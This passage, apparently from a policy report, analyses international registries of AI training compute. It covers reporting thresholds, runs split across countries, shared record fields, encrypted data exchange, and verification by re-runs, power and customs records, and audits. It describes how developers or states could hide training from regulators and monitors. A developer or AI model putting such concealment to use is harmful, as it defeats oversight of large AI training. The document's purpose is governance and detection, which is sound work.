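| MIRI's draft treaty: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 4.9 × 10²² | 50 years |
| Proposal to regulate from 10¹⁷ operations per second | 101 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.9 years |
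| Norwegian and EU data-center rules: 500 kilowatts | about 400 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| US remote-access rule: 12 million TPP | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 days |
| Proposal to regulate from 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,011 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 289 days |
| US proposal of 2024: 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 days |

The highest of these thresholds is more than 6,000 times the lowest. If Norway adopted the draft treaty's threshold and Canada adopted the 2024 US proposal's, a merged file could list hundreds of clusters in Norway and none in Canada, even if Canada had more chips.

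The power thresholds are the least reliable to convert, because a 500-kilowatt building may hold no AI chips. Counting chips without recording their type is also misleading. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the Nvidia B200, a successor to the H100, at 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so only 333 of them reach 12 million TPP. An inventory of 20,000 chips could represent 6,300 H100-equivalents if they were A100s, or 45,500 if they were B200s.

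Total operations are hard to standardize because governments may count 8-bit operations differently. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the Californian developer had used 8-bit numbers throughout its sixty-day run in Norway, the same chips at the same utilization would have performed about 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 4.1 × 10²⁵. One government might report the larger figure, while another might convert it to 16-bit operations and report half as many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the higher of the two figures, which prevents developers from getting under a threshold by switching to shorter numbers.

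Governments would also have to agree on which compute to count. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run and another tenth of that for later training. The total of about 1.05 × 10²⁵ passes the EU's threshold, but a country with the same threshold that counted only the main run, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would leave the model out. They acknowledge that no standard method exists, but consider the exact details unimportant while the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for estimating a model's size, but less so when two officials have to decide whether entries of 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵ describe the same run.

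### One run in three countries

Imagine that the Californian developer trains a larger model, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and divides the work equally among data centers in Norway, Malaysia and Canada. At 40 percent utilization, each would need about 19,500 H100s for sixty days. Suppose also that each country requires operators to report any training above 10²⁶ FLOP on their machines. Each operator performs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody reports the run, although the full run exceeds all three countries' threshold.

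If the threshold were lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, all three operators would have to report their parts of the run. The developer could still keep the run unreported by splitting it across more sites, but it would need at least 12 to get under a threshold of 10²⁵ and at least 120 for 10²⁴. The additional paperwork seems manageable. The draft treaty estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the research group Epoch AI counted about 30 above 10²⁵.

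The three countries could instead require a report whenever any part of a run above 10²⁶ takes place on their territory. The developer would then have to disclose the size of the whole run, because no operator knows it. Alternatively, the countries could ask operators to report each customer's rented capacity under a shared identifier for the developer. If the reporting threshold were 758 H100-equivalents, the developer would be far above it at each of the three data centers. Officials who compared their files would see the same developer using 58,500 chips at once. To stay below the threshold everywhere and still finish in sixty days, the developer would have to rent from 78 data centers.

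When three operators in different countries each host part of one large training run, simply merging the national files can misrepresent it. If each operator reports its own share, the merged file shows three medium-sized runs. If the developer reports the whole run in each country, the merged file shows three large runs.

| Reporting rule | Entry in each country | What the merged file shows |
|---|---|---|
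| Operators report local shares above 10²⁶ FLOP | None | No run |
| Operators report local shares above 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ | Three runs, with the correct total |
| Developer reports the whole run in each country | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Three runs, totaling 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Each entry gives the share, the whole and a run number | 4 × 10²⁵ of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | One run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Officials can also use the last row to tell whether a country is missing. If Malaysia didn't take part, the Norwegian and Canadian entries would add up to only 8 × 10²⁵, and officials would know to ask where the remaining third of the training took place.

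A run in a single country can also appear twice. In the original Norwegian example, the operator might report 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Norway while the developer notifies the European Commission of the same amount. Chips can be counted twice too. The Global Compute Registry that Behrens and colleagues propose would collect reports from whoever possesses a large cluster. If the leasing company in Luxembourg and the operator in Norway both considered themselves the possessor, the registry would count 20,000 chips as 40,000. The simplest remedy is to count chips only in the country where they are located, and to record whether a report comes from a developer, an operator or a chip owner.

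Countries could share a low reporting threshold without having to regulate the same models. Norway, Malaysia and Canada could all record training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and each could then decide whether to require safety tests at 10²⁵, at 10²⁶ or not at all. Countries should therefore find it easier to agree on what to record than on limits, on which opinions vary widely. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a compute limit, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

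### Training across distant sites

How much this problem matters depends on whether developers can train one model at several sites far apart. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site keep a full copy of the model, train it on a different part of the data, and only occasionally combine its changes with those of the other sites.

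Startups have already used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These models are small by the standards of the largest developers. By the usual formula, training 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, and reaching the threshold would take about 167 trillion tokens. These examples show that long-distance training works, but not that anyone has used the ordinary internet for a run above the EU's threshold.

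The amount of data that sites must exchange is not a large obstacle to training a model across them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Changes to 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, amount to 160 gigabits, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in under three minutes. For a model with 450 billion parameters, a connection of 25 gigabits per second would take about five minutes. It is uncertain whether a model that large would learn as well with such infrequent exchanges.

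A developer might divide a run among data centers for innocent reasons, such as no single one having 58,500 chips to spare, but it could also do so to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a large cash deposit into several small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. Each operator might notice regular bursts of data going to the same internet addresses, but would struggle to recognize them as part of a larger run unless operators shared information. The developer could also vary the timing to hide the pattern.

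The US remote-access rule's definition of "linked data centers" and the draft treaty's definition of a cluster both count connected sites together. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on a task. It also limits the chips' combined memory to 1,280 gigabytes, because a group of slower chips with a lot of memory could be useful for illicit distributed training.

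A host state can copy either definition into its law, but it can't by itself apply the definition to sites in different countries. Norway can ask an operator whether its Norwegian data center is connected to one in Malaysia, but it needs the Malaysian record to find out how many chips the Malaysian site has.

### Names and numbers that match

Officials can combine entries about a developer only if they can tell which entries concern it. In the Norwegian example, the customer is a British subsidiary. The Malaysian operator might have signed with a Singaporean subsidiary, and the Canadian operator with the parent company. The three files would then name different companies, and the developer would appear to be three separate customers.

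Financial regulators already have a partial solution, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies around the world use in financial reporting. Its public database records many companies' parents. A registry could require the codes of both the customer and its ultimate parent. The remote-access rule already depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so operators with American chips will increasingly have to find this out anyway. A shell company could still hide its real owner, whether the registry used codes or names.

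Sites need permanent numbers because data centers change owners and several operators may share one building. The numbers would also connect records that are now separate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large facilities the researchers identified held only 15 percent of the chips. Outsiders can therefore often work out which company owns the chips but not which country they are in, which a host state's record could show.

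Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of where chips are, and five include reports on how companies use them. Serial numbers are the obvious identifier for the chips. If 5,000 chips disappear from Malaysia's inventory and 5,000 appear in Norway's, serial numbers show whether they are the same ones. The draft treaty calls for serial numbers "where available", which allows for gaps in the records of older equipment.

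Training runs have no standard identification numbers, so someone would have to issue them. The developer could register a planned run with one participating country, receive a number, and give it to every data-center operator that does part of the work. Operators would refuse to start a job above a certain size without it. A dishonest developer might register one large run as three small ones and get three numbers. The developer's company code would provide a second check, because three runs by the same parent company on the same dates would stand out.

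A register of models, such as the one McKernon and colleagues propose, wouldn't be enough by itself to join national records, because it groups models into families, and several runs in different countries could share an entry. Adding the run numbers to each entry would connect the model register to the registry of training runs.

### Counting on the same day

Suppose Malaysia counts its chips on March 31 and Norway on June 30, and a company ships 5,000 chips from Malaysia to Norway in May. Both countries would count them, but neither would if the chips went from Norway to Malaysia. Annual or twice-yearly reports can thus count some chips twice and miss others, even if every report is true. Countries could avoid this by counting on the same four days each year and listing chips in transit separately. The draft treaty's requirement to update the register at least every 90 days limits how old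 an entry can be, but wouldn't by itself make countries count on the same day.

Reports on training runs should use the runs' actual start and end dates rather than calendar years. If the sixty-day run in Norway began on December 1, calendar-year reports would divide it into two pieces of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and a country with a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would record neither. Reports should therefore give the total since the run began. A report filed before training starts should be labeled as a forecast, so that an official doesn't count the planned run and the finished one separately.

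### Permission to send the records abroad

Even when national records match perfectly, other countries cannot use them if the law forbids officials to share them. The legal obstacles depend on the type of information, and a well-designed record can avoid some of them.

Trade secrets are the main concern for companies. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information, but Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange it with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. This gives the EU a legal route for sharing developers' notifications. Each agreement should forbid the receiving government to pass a record on without the sender's consent, and specify what happens if someone requests the record under a freedom-of-information law.

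Data protection law is easier to deal with, because a record that names only companies, and gives an office address instead of an employee's, contains very little personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, restricts sending information about identifiable people to countries outside the European Economic Area. Records under the unadopted US know-your-customer rule would have contained a lot of this information, because the rule defined a customer's owner as an individual.

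Limits on how governments may use the data could cause the most serious dispute. US law restricts the release of export-control records held by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and host states worry about giving their own records to the United States. BIS warns that foreign companies involved in evading the new rule could be added to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. If Malaysia sent its customer file to a common registry, American officials might find a Malaysian operator that served a Chinese company without a license.

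Malaysia would probably want a guarantee that nobody would use its records for export enforcement. The United States would be reluctant to promise to ignore evidence that someone had broken its law. The countries might settle on a record that identifies the customer only for very large training runs, which would protect most of an operator's business. But American officials would most want to investigate those very large runs, so this compromise might not satisfy Malaysia.

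### Ways to exchange the data

Full exchange, in which every country automatically sends all its records to the others, is the most useful arrangement for finding split runs. It is also the most dangerous if someone steals the records. It requires every participant to trust all the others, so a country might accept it with two close allies but refuse it with twenty governments.

Countries would reveal much less if they exchanged records only on request. Norway could ask Malaysia about a particular developer, give its reasons, and receive only the relevant entries. Tax authorities have long used a similar arrangement. But an official needs a reason to ask. In the three-country example, Norway would see what looked like a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no reason to suspect that it was a third of a larger run, with the rest split equally between two other countries.

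Governments could also publish only totals, such as the number of H100-equivalents in the country and the share that foreign customers rent. These totals would be enough for the annual report Behrens and colleagues propose. They could reveal a large gap between the number of chips manufacturers sold and the number countries recorded, but they could never identify a split run. They also protect companies poorly in small markets. If Norway had only one large foreign customer, the total for foreign customers would be that customer's figure.

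Encrypted matching could let countries find shared customers without revealing their full files to each other. In one method, private set intersection, Norway, for example, would scramble each developer's code with a secret key and send the result to Malaysia, which would scramble it again with a different key. Malaysia would likewise scramble its own codes and send them to Norway for a second scrambling. The order of the keys does not affect the result, so a developer in both files would end up with the same doubly scrambled code. The two governments would learn which customers they have in common and very little about the rest.

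Scrambling the codes with a public formula alone would not be safe, because there are so few large developers that an official could identify them by scrambling every likely company's code and looking for matches.

Governments can then add up the training without revealing each country's part. Suppose each of the three shares of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is written as 4. Norway splits its 4 into three random-looking numbers, such as 9, −6 and 1, keeps one and sends one to each of the other countries. Malaysia and Canada do the same, perhaps with 2, 5 and −3 for Malaysia and −8, 3 and 9 for Canada. (A real system would draw the numbers from a far larger range.) Each country adds up the three numbers it now holds, and the results are 3, 2 and 7. These add up to 12, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Norway learns that the other two shares total 8, but not the size of each. With only two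 countries this protection disappears, because each can subtract its own share from the total.

Matching encrypted records depends on accurate identifiers. A single wrong character in a company code or an undisclosed subsidiary prevents a match. Encryption also doesn't remove the need for permission, because Malaysia would still learn from a match that a certain developer is using data centers in Norway. But lawmakers would have a smaller disclosure to approve, and a match would give officials the grounds they need to request the full entry.

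Encrypted matching followed by exchange on request looks like the best combination for a first agreement. Close allies could skip the encryption and automatically exchange a short list of developers, run numbers, dates and totals.

### A minimum common record

A common record would need a minimum of about ten fields to recognize a run, add up its parts and avoid counting it twice. The last column shows what the operator might enter for the original sixty-day run in Norway.

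| Field | What it is for | Norwegian example |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the company reporting | Keeps developers' and operators' reports from being added together | Operator |
| Codes of the developer and its ultimate parent | Brings together work bought through different subsidiaries | British subsidiary; Californian parent |
| Site number and host state | Shows which government can inspect, and counts each chip in one country | One site in Norway |
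| Run number | Connects parts of the same run | Number issued at registration |
| Start and end dates at the site | Reveals overlapping work and helps test whether the total is possible | Sixty days |
| Types and numbers of chips | Allows conversion into TPP or H100-equivalents | 20,000 H100s |
| Computation at the site | Provides the figures to add up | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Computation in the whole run | Shows whether the run passes a threshold and whether parts are missing | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
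| Counting method | Explains differences in number format, utilization and the training included | 16-bit numbers; 40 percent utilization; main run only |
| Date and status of the entry | Separates forecasts from results and replaces old entries | Final report |

No company in the example could complete this record alone. The operator knows the site, the chips and the dates, while the developer has to supply the size of the whole run and the type of training. The operator can still estimate how much computation took place at its own site. Heim and Koessler argue that operators can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning proprietary details about the model.

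The record leaves out much of what McKernon and colleagues want in a model register, including the training data, the model's design and its safety tests. Those details help a regulator judge a model but are no use for matching two entries. The record also omits security measures and the names of individuals. Serial numbers would stay in a separate national inventory, which the host state would search when another country asked about particular chips.

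Most of the ten fields already appear in some form in existing or proposed rules, but the run number would be new. Norway could introduce it alone by requiring developers to obtain one before using more than, say, 758 H100-equivalents in the country. Norway's first entries would cover only work done there, but a second country that adopted the same form could immediately start matching its own entries with Norway's.

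## Whether the reports could be checked

A match between two countries' entries shows only that someone gave both governments the same figures. If the Californian developer understated its run to the Norwegian operator and repeated the false total to the European Commission, the entries would still match. Officials would need evidence that the developer didn't supply to discover the lie.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two questions: whether the declared uses of computing power are accurately described and within the rules, and whether any use is undeclared. It adapts this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's declarations are correct and complete.

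The developer in the Norwegian example could cheat in several ways. It could understate its training data, or openly declare a run that lacked a required approval and hope nobody noticed. It could also secretly train another model on the 20,000 declared chips, or use chips in an unregistered building. A cheater will pick whichever method is hardest to detect, so a verification regime is only about as good as its weakest check. For example, even a perfect audit of the declared run would not find the unregistered building.

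Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Running 2,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but about six times the legal maximum in MIRI's draft treaty. Methods that work at this scale could support a registry of the largest runs but still be too coarse to enforce that treaty.

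### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle answer both questions alone, so a regime that combined several would have backups.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and model a chip ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Devices that tap the network between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Analysis is an unsolved problem; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
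| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of sample work | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Operators could add sensors to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that employees know about | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with employees | Inconsistencies in a company's account | Could start with little preparation |
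| National intelligence | Any violation, perhaps without the suspect's cooperation | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chips could provide the most detailed evidence, a digitally signed record of what they computed. But a state could tamper with chips in its own data centers, and chip security has a mixed record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. If existing chips were unsuitable, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests on protected hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot is weak evidence that the hardware would withstand a hostile government, because all the participants were cooperating.

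Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can inspect them before installation. But a single network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that aims to make taps usable between rivals. Neither side has to trust any particular device, except for simple analog parts that anyone can inspect, because the system repeats computations, cross-checks the results and keeps the equipment under physical surveillance.

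The verification layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would require many people to stay quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, for the same length of time, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. A government could respond by using a small team of loyal staff, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

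Estimates of how long the technical methods would take to prepare vary with how much the methods have to prove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. It also estimated that one kind of secure processor, which operators could attach to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test, and that most other methods would need years of research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that a narrower set of measures, meant to make training impractical, might take about a year to put in place.

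The two years have now passed, and the technical tools still aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The delay doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the estimate assumed that someone would do the work. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on this kind of processor.

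### What a log of chip use can prove

A chip-use registry, the operator's log of workloads, gives only weak assurance if its entries contain little detail. The Norwegian operator might record that 20,000 chips spent sixty days training one model. It could make the same entry even if the chips had spent half of that time training a different model.

KYC rules could be a first step toward such a log, but they are unlikely to help with international verification because they rely on the operator to check its customer. This is reasonable when Norway regulates companies, because the operator has its own business to protect and could be penalized for lying. But between rival states, the operator, the customer and even the chip maker might all be helping their government cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out many of the usual ways of checking computers, which depend on trusting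 at least one of these parties.

An inspector could check a detailed training record by repeating parts of the training. The developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. The inspector would choose some intervals at random and rerun each one from the copy saved at its start. If the record is accurate, the result should closely match the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, but in some experiments these differences were small compared with those caused by cheating.

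The inspector can re-run a sample of the training run instead of all of it. Suppose the record divides the sixty days into 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 100 of them. An inspector who re-ran 30 intervals chosen at random would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one fake. At the original speed, this would take 3 percent of the computing in the run, or 600 H100s for sixty days. Norway would therefore need access to a sizable cluster of its own to check one developer.

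A developer might fabricate a sequence of saved models that passed the test, or hide finished results in its code so that the re-run only appeared to compute them. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data. They could also test whether each saved model showed traces of the data it had supposedly just been trained on. Baker and colleagues are unsure which combination of tests would be enough.

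The full record would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so few companies would send it to a ministry. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the samples on a cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the developer would control what information left the room, perhaps only a yes or a no. Norway's registry could then hold a short entry and a digital fingerprint of the full record. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer couldn't alter it undetected before an inspection.

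Some researchers would start with an easier task, checking that chips run only permitted, finished models. This could support a worldwide pause on training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. A registry of training runs needs this harder kind of check because the runs it lists are supposed to be legal.

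### Matching the developer's total with the operator's hours

Until re-runs are practical, a host state can compare what the developer says it computed with the time that the operator's chips were running. Baker and colleagues use this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

In the Norwegian example, 20,000 chips running for sixty days make 28.8 million chip-hours. The developer declares 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its model's size and training data. The number of hours this explains depends heavily on the utilization that officials assume:

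| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | FLOP possible in the leftover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 28.4 million | 0.4 million | 5 × 10²³ |
| 45 percent | 25.3 million | 3.5 million | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 percent | 22.8 million | 6.0 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 40 percent utilization, the two reports match almost exactly. If the developer could achieve 50 percent, it would have had time for a hidden run above the EU's threshold. Officials couldn't dismiss this possibility, because Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50 percent. They would want to assume a high figure so that an efficient cheater couldn't hide training in the hours it saved, but an honest developer with slower software would then be unable to explain all its time. One remedy is to help that developer speed up its software.

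The comparison is much better at catching large lies. If the developer declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its total would fall to 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips would then have run at only 13 percent of their peak speed for two months, which a developer would be unlikely to accept when spending tens of millions of dollars. A developer might also overstate a declared run to hide chip hours it had spent on something else.

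An operator can also provide evidence about the type of work its chips are doing. In a 2026 test, Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy when the operator acted in good faith, using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. But the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes a method for detecting runs that a developer splits up to avoid a rule, based on what cloud companies can realistically observe. Both methods suit a host state that trusts its data-center operators but suspects one of their customers.

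### Audited accounts of a developer's computing

Norway's records cover only the chips in Norway, while a large developer may use data centers in a dozen countries. A company-wide account would show whether the chip hours reported in each country add up to the company's total. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their computing among research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants developers to slow the arrival of more capable models, and the disclosures would let a company prove that it was doing so.

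The auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no hidden computing. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development depends on this, including plans that don't limit computing directly. For example, a company could promise to monitor all its AI systems and then switch the monitoring off on chips that the auditors didn't know about.

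*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a companion design, describes the accounts in detail. Each developer would log all its work in chip-hours, with the type of chip, the time, the user and, for most work other than research, the model. For research jobs, the log would also point to the code and data. The developer would convert the hours into a common unit, classify each job, estimate how much capacity was idle and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer had classified as something other than making models more capable. In the paper's example, a developer spends 66 percent of its computing on making models more capable, and the plan would cut this to 20 percent.

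Dean and Larsen say that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about developers using outside computing that doesn't appear in their logs, or labeling research on more capable models as something harmless. Host states could help detect the outside computing. If Norway's operator reported 28.8 million chip-hours for the Californian developer and the developer's log showed only 20 million in Norway, the auditor would know to investigate the missing 8.8 million. The operator's report would do little to expose false labels, since the operator doesn't know the purpose of the research.

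Dean and Larsen think additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to deceive them. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not the result of an audit. If the error means that up to 6 percent of a company's computing could be missing or mislabeled, the consequences depend on the company's size. In the Norwegian run, 6 percent is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a developer with a million H100s, it is 60,000 chips, which could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in sixty days. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had cut its research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing but might miss a forbidden run.

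The auditors would also need consistent rules about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles meant to limit manipulation without discouraging safety work. For example, a developer close to a threshold might skip some safety tests if the computing used for those tests counted toward its total.

### Comparing inventories with sales and electricity

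Sellers, customs officials and electricity companies keep records for their own reasons, and a host state can compare these with what the operator declares. Suppose invoices and customs forms show 26,000 H100s arriving at the Norwegian data center. The operator declares 20,000 in use and 1,000 that are spare or broken, which leaves 5,000 unaccounted for.

Electricity records could help find them. The servers for 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts, so they use about 36,000 megawatt-hours over sixty days. If cooling and other equipment add 10 to 20 percent, the site should use between 39,600 and 43,200 megawatt-hours.

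| Record | Source | Figure for the sixty days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | Seller and customs | 26,000 |
| Chips declared | Operator | 21,000, of which 20,000 in use |
| Electricity expected for 20,000 chips | Calculation | 39,600 to 43,200 MWh |
| Electricity expected for 25,000 chips | Calculation | 49,500 to 54,000 MWh |
| Electricity supplied | Grid company | 50,000 MWh |

The electricity bill is consistent with 25,000 working chips rather than 20,000, so the 5,000 missing chips may well be running in the same building. In sixty days at 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. The operator might also have an innocent explanation, such as having sent the chips to another site and used the extra power for ordinary servers. The discrepancy in the records would give officials good reason to visit the building, where they could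 find out which explanation is correct.

Electricity data is much less useful without the sales records. Because officials don't know exactly how much power the cooling uses, an operator with efficient cooling could run about 1,800 extra H100s and stay within the expected range. In a year, those chips could perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. An operator could also draw power from its own generators, which wouldn't show up on the grid company's meter. Meters on each row of servers would reduce the uncertainty, but someone would have to install them and prevent tampering.

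Sales records have gaps too. Epoch AI's researchers couldn't trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner, which is 225 times as many as the Norwegian data center holds. Governments could narrow these gaps by requiring sellers to report serial numbers and delivery addresses, but they could still lose track of a chip after its first sale if it changed hands several times.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

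Satellites can help find an undeclared data center, especially with infrared images that show waste heat. But an operator could put the chips underground, underwater or inside a building that appears to have another purpose. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. They add that hiding a site takes more contractors and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on the chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start at the factory and follow each chip. Distributed training makes searching for buildings even less promising, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts for its servers, so it is much easier to disguise than a data center that uses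 hundreds of megawatts.

Chips could also report their approximate location. A chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far it could be from each server. If a reply came back within one millisecond, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometers of the server, since no signal travels faster than light. This would let Norway check that a chip was still in the right region without sending an inspector. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine and fake the location. Older chips without a suitable key would need an added processor or a physical inspection.

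Chips that companies bought before tracking began are a particular problem, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still determine where many of them are and who owns them. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find.

### When the host, the operator or the developer is the suspect

A host state can do several of these checks without a treaty. It can write a right of entry into its reporting law, obtain customs and electricity records, and train inspectors. If 5 percent of the operator's 20,000 declared chips were missing, an inspector who checked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This test wouldn't reveal undeclared chips in a locked room, so the inspector should also compare the building with its construction plans. A host state could also offer a test site. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends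 building a fully verifiable data center where engineers could find out which methods work.

How much these checks are worth depends on who might be lying:

| Suspect | Evidence the suspect doesn't control | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Operator's hours, power readings and customer records | Runs in other countries; the real purpose of a declared job |
| Operator | Host's inspections, electricity and customs data; developer's own log | Small amounts of hidden work; chips at another site |
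| Host state | Foreign inspectors, sellers' records abroad, satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence | Military sites closed to inspectors; smuggled or domestically made chips |

The national records are most useful when only the developer is under suspicion. The operator in Norway has no obvious reason to hide the Californian company's run, and the Norwegian government has even less. The evidence is weaker if the developer also owns the data center, because the same company then reports both the total FLOP and the chip-hours. Norway would have to rely on its own visits, meters and customs forms, which could reveal thousands of extra chips but not what the declared ones were computing.

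It may also be unclear whom to blame. If foreign inspectors found a secret run in Norway, the developer might have deceived the operator, or the two might have worked together with the government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Whether a party reported promptly would then be evidence of whether it was involved. Norway could therefore look more complicit if it collected electricity data and never looked at it than if it had not collected the data.

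When the host government is the suspect, almost everything in a national registry loses its value as evidence, because the government employs the inspectors and customs officers and can put pressure on the electricity company. Other countries would want to send their own inspectors and choose which buildings to visit. If the government refused, they could still compare its chip inventory with the sales records of foreign chip makers, but those records would not cover chips made in the country.

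## Whether a registry is worth having without the United States and China

That gap would be widest in China, which makes AI chips of its own. The problem may not come up soon, because neither China nor the United States has agreed to anything that would put its training runs into a shared registry. Host states such as Norway and Malaysia have to decide whether to start a registry without those two countries.

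### Where the chips are

The best current estimate combines customs records with domestic production figures. On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the United States' share of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 percent went to the rest of the world. These are cumulative totals, so they don't show exactly which chips are running today.

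Epoch AI found similar shares in an older count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, with about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Richardson and colleagues cited a lower American share, 54 percent, but Epoch AI's figures cover AI chips specifically. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the AI computing power in the country.

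No public record lists where developers train their largest models, so outsiders infer it from where the largest data centers are. In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers using satellite images and building permits. The five with the most computing power were all in the United States, so the largest training runs probably take place there too. A chart by the commentator Poleg attributes nearly all the training compute of leading models to the United States and China, but it assigns compute to the country associated with each model rather than the country where the chips are.

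The table shows how much training some of these sites could do in sixty days if they used every chip for one run at 40 percent utilization.

| Data center | H100-equivalents | FLOP possible in sixty days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
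| The Norwegian example | 20,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Stargate UAE, as projected for early 2028 | 2,021,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |

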